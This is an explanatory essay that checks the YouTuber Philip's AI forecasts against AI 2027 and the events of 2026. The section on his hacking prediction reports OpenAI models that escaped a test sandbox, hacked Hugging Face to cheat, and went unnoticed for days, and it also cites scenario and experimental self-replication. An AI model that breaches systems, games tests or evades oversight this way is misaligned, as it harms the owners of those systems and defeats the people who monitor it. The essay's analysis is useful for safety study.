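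By early 2026 self-improvement had become a regular subject on the channel. In January Philip covered a nearly 20,000-word essay by Amodei in *Claude AI Co-founder Publishes 4 Big Claims about Near Future*. According to the video's notes, Amodei expects scaling and recursion to take AI from automating coding to automating all of engineering. The notes don't include Philip's verdict, but he links there to what he labels a "counter" by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Two episodes in March had chapters called "Closing the Loop" and "Automated Researcher", and for the second Philip linked to a report on OpenAI's plans to build one.

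According to Summify's *Claude Mythos*, a machine-made summary of Philip's April video on the model, Anthropic said that Mythos could not yet dramatically accelerate AI development. The model struggled with ambiguous week-long tasks and with understanding an organisation's priorities, lacked taste, and failed to verify its results. When Anthropic checked claims that Mythos had independently made major research contributions, it found that the model had mostly carried out approaches that people had specified. These weaknesses closely match Philip's objections about messy work and the choice of experiments. Wiblin (2026) read the same Anthropic report and also concluded, in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, that the model probably wasn't building its replacement yet.

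According to Summify's account of the video, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. But the company estimated that doubling the speed of AI progress might take a productivity gain of about 40 times, because limited computing power would hold research back.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had made a similar assumption in AI 2027, so this doesn't refute their forecast. They assumed that coding 100 times faster would make algorithmic progress five times faster. They attribute about half of all AI progress to growing compute, so if compute kept growing at its usual pace, overall progress would be about three times faster. That is close to Anthropic's estimate that 40 times the productivity would double progress. They forecast superintelligence within about a year because they expect AI to acquire research taste soon after it masters coding. Mythos's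 lack of research taste was therefore better evidence against a rapid takeoff than the productivity figures.

### Anthropic's code output and Jack Clark's forecast

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Its research may not have sped up as much, because computing power still limits how many experiments the company can run.

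In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 there would more likely than not be an AI that could make a better version of itself "completely autonomously" when asked. In AI 2027, superintelligence has existed for a year by then.

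## His own predictions, and the events he thought unlikely

The video on AI 2027 also contains Philip's most testable forecast. In the scenario, Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection and use that base to pursue other goals. Philip predicted in *AI CEO* that "models, even by 2030, will not be able to do this", meaning fully autonomously and with "95 or 99% reliability". If models could do it by February 2027, he said, "then I will admit I am wrong".

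The reliability figures are Philip's own. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave none, and called the model's performance over the following weeks "unknown and in doubt". A model could therefore match their description and still fall short of Philip's. His promise to admit error runs only to February 2027, but a success in 2028 would also refute his prediction.

He argued that such a model would need to have very few flaws, because the whole plan would fail if it couldn't do one part reliably. If a plan has 20 steps and each must work the first time, a 95% chance of the plan succeeding requires 99.7% reliability on every step. But a model looking for a way into a network can usually try again after a failure. The argument applies better to hiding, where one mistake can alert the defenders.

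### What models had done by December 2026

| Philip's condition | Met? |
|---|---|
| Hacks into AI servers | Yes |
| Acts fully autonomously | Yes, in break-ins |
| Succeeds 95–99% of the time | One attack can't show this |
| Copies itself to the servers | Not by a leading model, as far as is publicly known |
| Evades detection | For days, with little sign of trying |

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment with no direct internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fortune, 2026). The models were taking a cybersecurity test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, they were trying to cheat and thought the company's servers might hold the answers. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and gained administrator access to several clusters, according to the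 timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Agents in a separate test then broke into OpenAI's own systems. This meets Philip's conditions on hacking and autonomy, 15 months after he made the prediction.

The attack is weaker evidence of reliability. The 700 agents don't count as 700 separate successes because, according to 80,000 Hours, hundreds of them joined only after one had made a breakthrough. Testing Philip's figures would take many separate attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. It takes 59 successes in a row to show 95% reliability, and 299 to show 99%.

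Copying itself is a separate problem for an AI system. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay checking Aschenbrenner's forecasts, cites an experiment in which 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. But copying files in a test environment is much easier than moving a leading model's weights out of a guarded data centre and finding enough chips to run them. Agents that run code on someone else's server may still depend on their developer's computers for every decision they make.

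The evidence on evasion is harder to interpret. Hugging Face locked out the last agents on 13 July, about two days after the attack began, and reported the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI seems to have learned only several days later that its models were responsible. That delay is stronger evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than about the models' ability to hide.

Philip's prediction still holds as he worded it, but it now depends on copying, evasion and reliability. Hacking alone is enough to raise alarm. OpenAI's highest risk level, "critical", covers a model that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the July attack appeared to reach that level.

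### What Philip has said since about AI hacking

In April 2025 Philip joked that if AI could really do all this, his headlines would be something like "oh my god, it can hack everything". Seven months later he put "Models Can Auto-Hack Govts" in the title of an episode about Anthropic's report on a spying campaign in which Claude hacked government agencies. My Podcast Data lists chapters called "This Will be Re-used" and "Hallucinating Hacker", so he discussed both the threat and the model's unreliability. People directed the campaign, so it didn't meet his condition of full autonomy.

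According to Summify, he said in his April 2026 video on Claude Mythos that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD. He added that a chart of its successful attacks looked less dramatic once Anthropic removed bugs the model had exploited repeatedly. His larger worry was that security might fall permanently behind if fixing software takes people longer than developing the next model.

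In August, Philip covered the Hugging Face attack and traced the behaviour to training, according to Summify's *Sam Altman: 'AGI in 2026', just as Models Start to [Mis]Train Themselves*. A model that couldn't solve a problem had hacked its way to the answer, and the training process rewarded it for finishing. OpenAI discovered this only afterwards, because AI increasingly does the monitoring. He also said the agents rarely reasoned about evading human detection, so the attack is weak evidence of how well they could hide if they tried.

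Summify's *AI Explained* page lists later episodes, including "OpenAI Security: Controlling Models is Now 'Hell'" and "AI Labs Warn Race Makes Breach 'Inevitable'". The episode notes and summaries don't mention the 2030 prediction, though he may have returned to it in the videos.

### The January 2025 prediction

Three months before the AI 2027 video, Philip made a forecast that was far too optimistic about AI. He began *OpenAI Backtracks, Gunning for Superintelligence* with a change in Sam Altman's timeline. Altman had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that OpenAI might accomplish what it set out to do by 2030 or 2031, but he now told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

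Altman had also made his definition more demanding, describing AGI as a system that can do the work of very skilled people in important jobs. Philip told viewers to note the shift rather than believe the date. He pointed out that OpenAI had a financial interest in the definition, because Microsoft would lose its rights to any OpenAI technology that counted as AGI. According to AI Explained, by August 2026 Altman was declaring in Time magazine that AGI was imminent.

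Philip then turned to whether models could automate "large swathes of the economy", in the words of the notes to AI Explained's *OpenAI Backtracks on Superintelligence + Altman Brings His Timeline Forward*. He used TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 office tasks in a simulated software company. Its creators chose common types of work from a database of American jobs, leaving out physical labour and giving more weight to better-paid work. The tasks included booking a meeting room, analysing a spreadsheet and screening job applications, with Claude playing the model's colleagues. The best model completed 24% of the tasks, and Philip predicted "84% by the end of 2025".

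He based this on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. By his account, GPT-4 had scored roughly 24% on it 18 months earlier, o1-preview had reached 70% about a year later, and o3 had reached 87%. He expected reinforcement learning to bring a similar rise in performance on office tasks. But the two starting points are hard to compare, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing gets about 25%, while a model that completes 24% of office tasks already has some useful skill.

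The prediction very probably failed. Frank Xu and colleagues, who created the test, reported in a 2025 update to their paper that the best agent scored about 30%. Neither the notes to Philip's year-end review, *What the Freakiness of 2025 in AI Tells Us About 2026*, nor Summify's piece of the same title mentions the 84%.

Philip had himself said that the main difficulty was that one mistake can ruin a long task. Models struggled to close pop-up windows, and one that couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask gave another user that colleague's name. In January he expected training to overcome such problems within a year, but in April he used much the same problem to argue that models wouldn't manage a long hacking operation by 2030. He was too optimistic about office work and too pessimistic about hacking. One likely reason is that a computer can easily check whether a break-in worked,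 which makes it easier to train models to hack than to do work that depends on colleagues and common sense.

### Stolen weights and the race with China

Philip also doubted several events in AI 2027. The first was that China would gain a great deal by stealing American model weights. AI 2027 says that if China stole Agent-1 in early 2026, it could speed up its research by nearly 50%. Philip replied that, judging by DeepSeek and Meta's disappointing Llama 4, it was "almost equally likely" that the West would steal China's weights. He added that the West might not even need to steal them, because the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to download. He thought Aschenbrenner and Amodei shared the scenario's assumption of a ruthless race, which he found hard to reconcile with DeepSeek giving its research away.

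Philip was right that China would stay close, and Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models. According to Summify, his review of 2025 included GLM 4.7, a Chinese model that challenged the leaders on several benchmarks. In 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, prompted talk of a second "DeepSeek moment", which the Washington think tank CSIS discussed in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"*. But a strong public model doesn't remove the motive for theft, because the spies in AI 2027 steal a model that OpenBrain hasn't released.

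How much a company gains by stealing a model depends on the model it already has. If a Chinese company's own AI sped up its algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4, stealing a model that gives 1.5 would add only about 7%. But if its own model gave 1.5 and it stole one that gave 3, the figure for Agent-2, its progress would be twice as fast. So Philip's objection is strong against the theft of Agent-1 but weaker against the theft of Agent-2.

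He also said that AI 2027 overemphasized weights, and that progress before 2030 would depend more on data. The dispute over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, partly supports him. Fortune's *OpenAI's Models Learned To Hack. Should We Be Worried?* (2026) reports that US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5.

Distillation requires access to a model's answers, not its weights. If the accusation is right, Moonshot has gained from an American model without the kind of theft that AI 2027 describes. Taking something from an American rival would still fit the race the scenario describes.

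A company can publish weights to win users while still racing, so American policy is better evidence for Philip's doubts about the race. Aschenbrenner had expected tighter export controls, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that Washington scrapped a rule restricting AI chip exports in May 2025, and that in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

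### Pentagon contracts

In AI 2027, the Department of Defense quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly for cybersecurity, data analysis and research in late 2026. This confused Philip, who said OpenAI had already been working with the Pentagon for at least a year. His notes link to a January 2024 Bloomberg report about OpenAI's work with the US military on cybersecurity tools.

He was right, and the gap has since widened. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes Claude as the first AI model authorised for use on classified networks. In February 2026 Philip devoted an episode to the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The notes for his next episode, on AI Explained, link to a report that the military had used Claude in its Iran campaign. AI 2027 was too slow here,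 whereas most of Philip's objections are that it moves too fast. The date of the military's involvement has little effect on its forecast of superintelligence, which depends on research inside the company.

### Public concern

AI 2027 charts the share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem. The share is 4% in early 2027, when Agent-2 could survive and copy itself outside the company, and 8% that June. Philip found this absurd. He said that if his friends and family heard that an AI could replicate itself and hack, more than 4% of people would call it the most important issue.

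But in the AI 2027 scenario, most people haven't heard about Agent-2. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, and only a small circle knows everything it can do. The real events of 2026 are a better test of Philip's argument, because the Hugging Face attack became public within days. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranks it among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. OpenAI slowed its development of new models and helped rally the industry behind an open letter.

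That was the industry's reaction, and the public's may differ. The survey question asks people to name the most important problem, so someone can be very worried about AI and still answer "prices" or "immigration". In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but the question didn't ask them to rank it against other issues. Philip's objection needs stronger evidence than that. The share of people naming AI as the most important problem would have to rise well above 8% after they had learned of the July attack.
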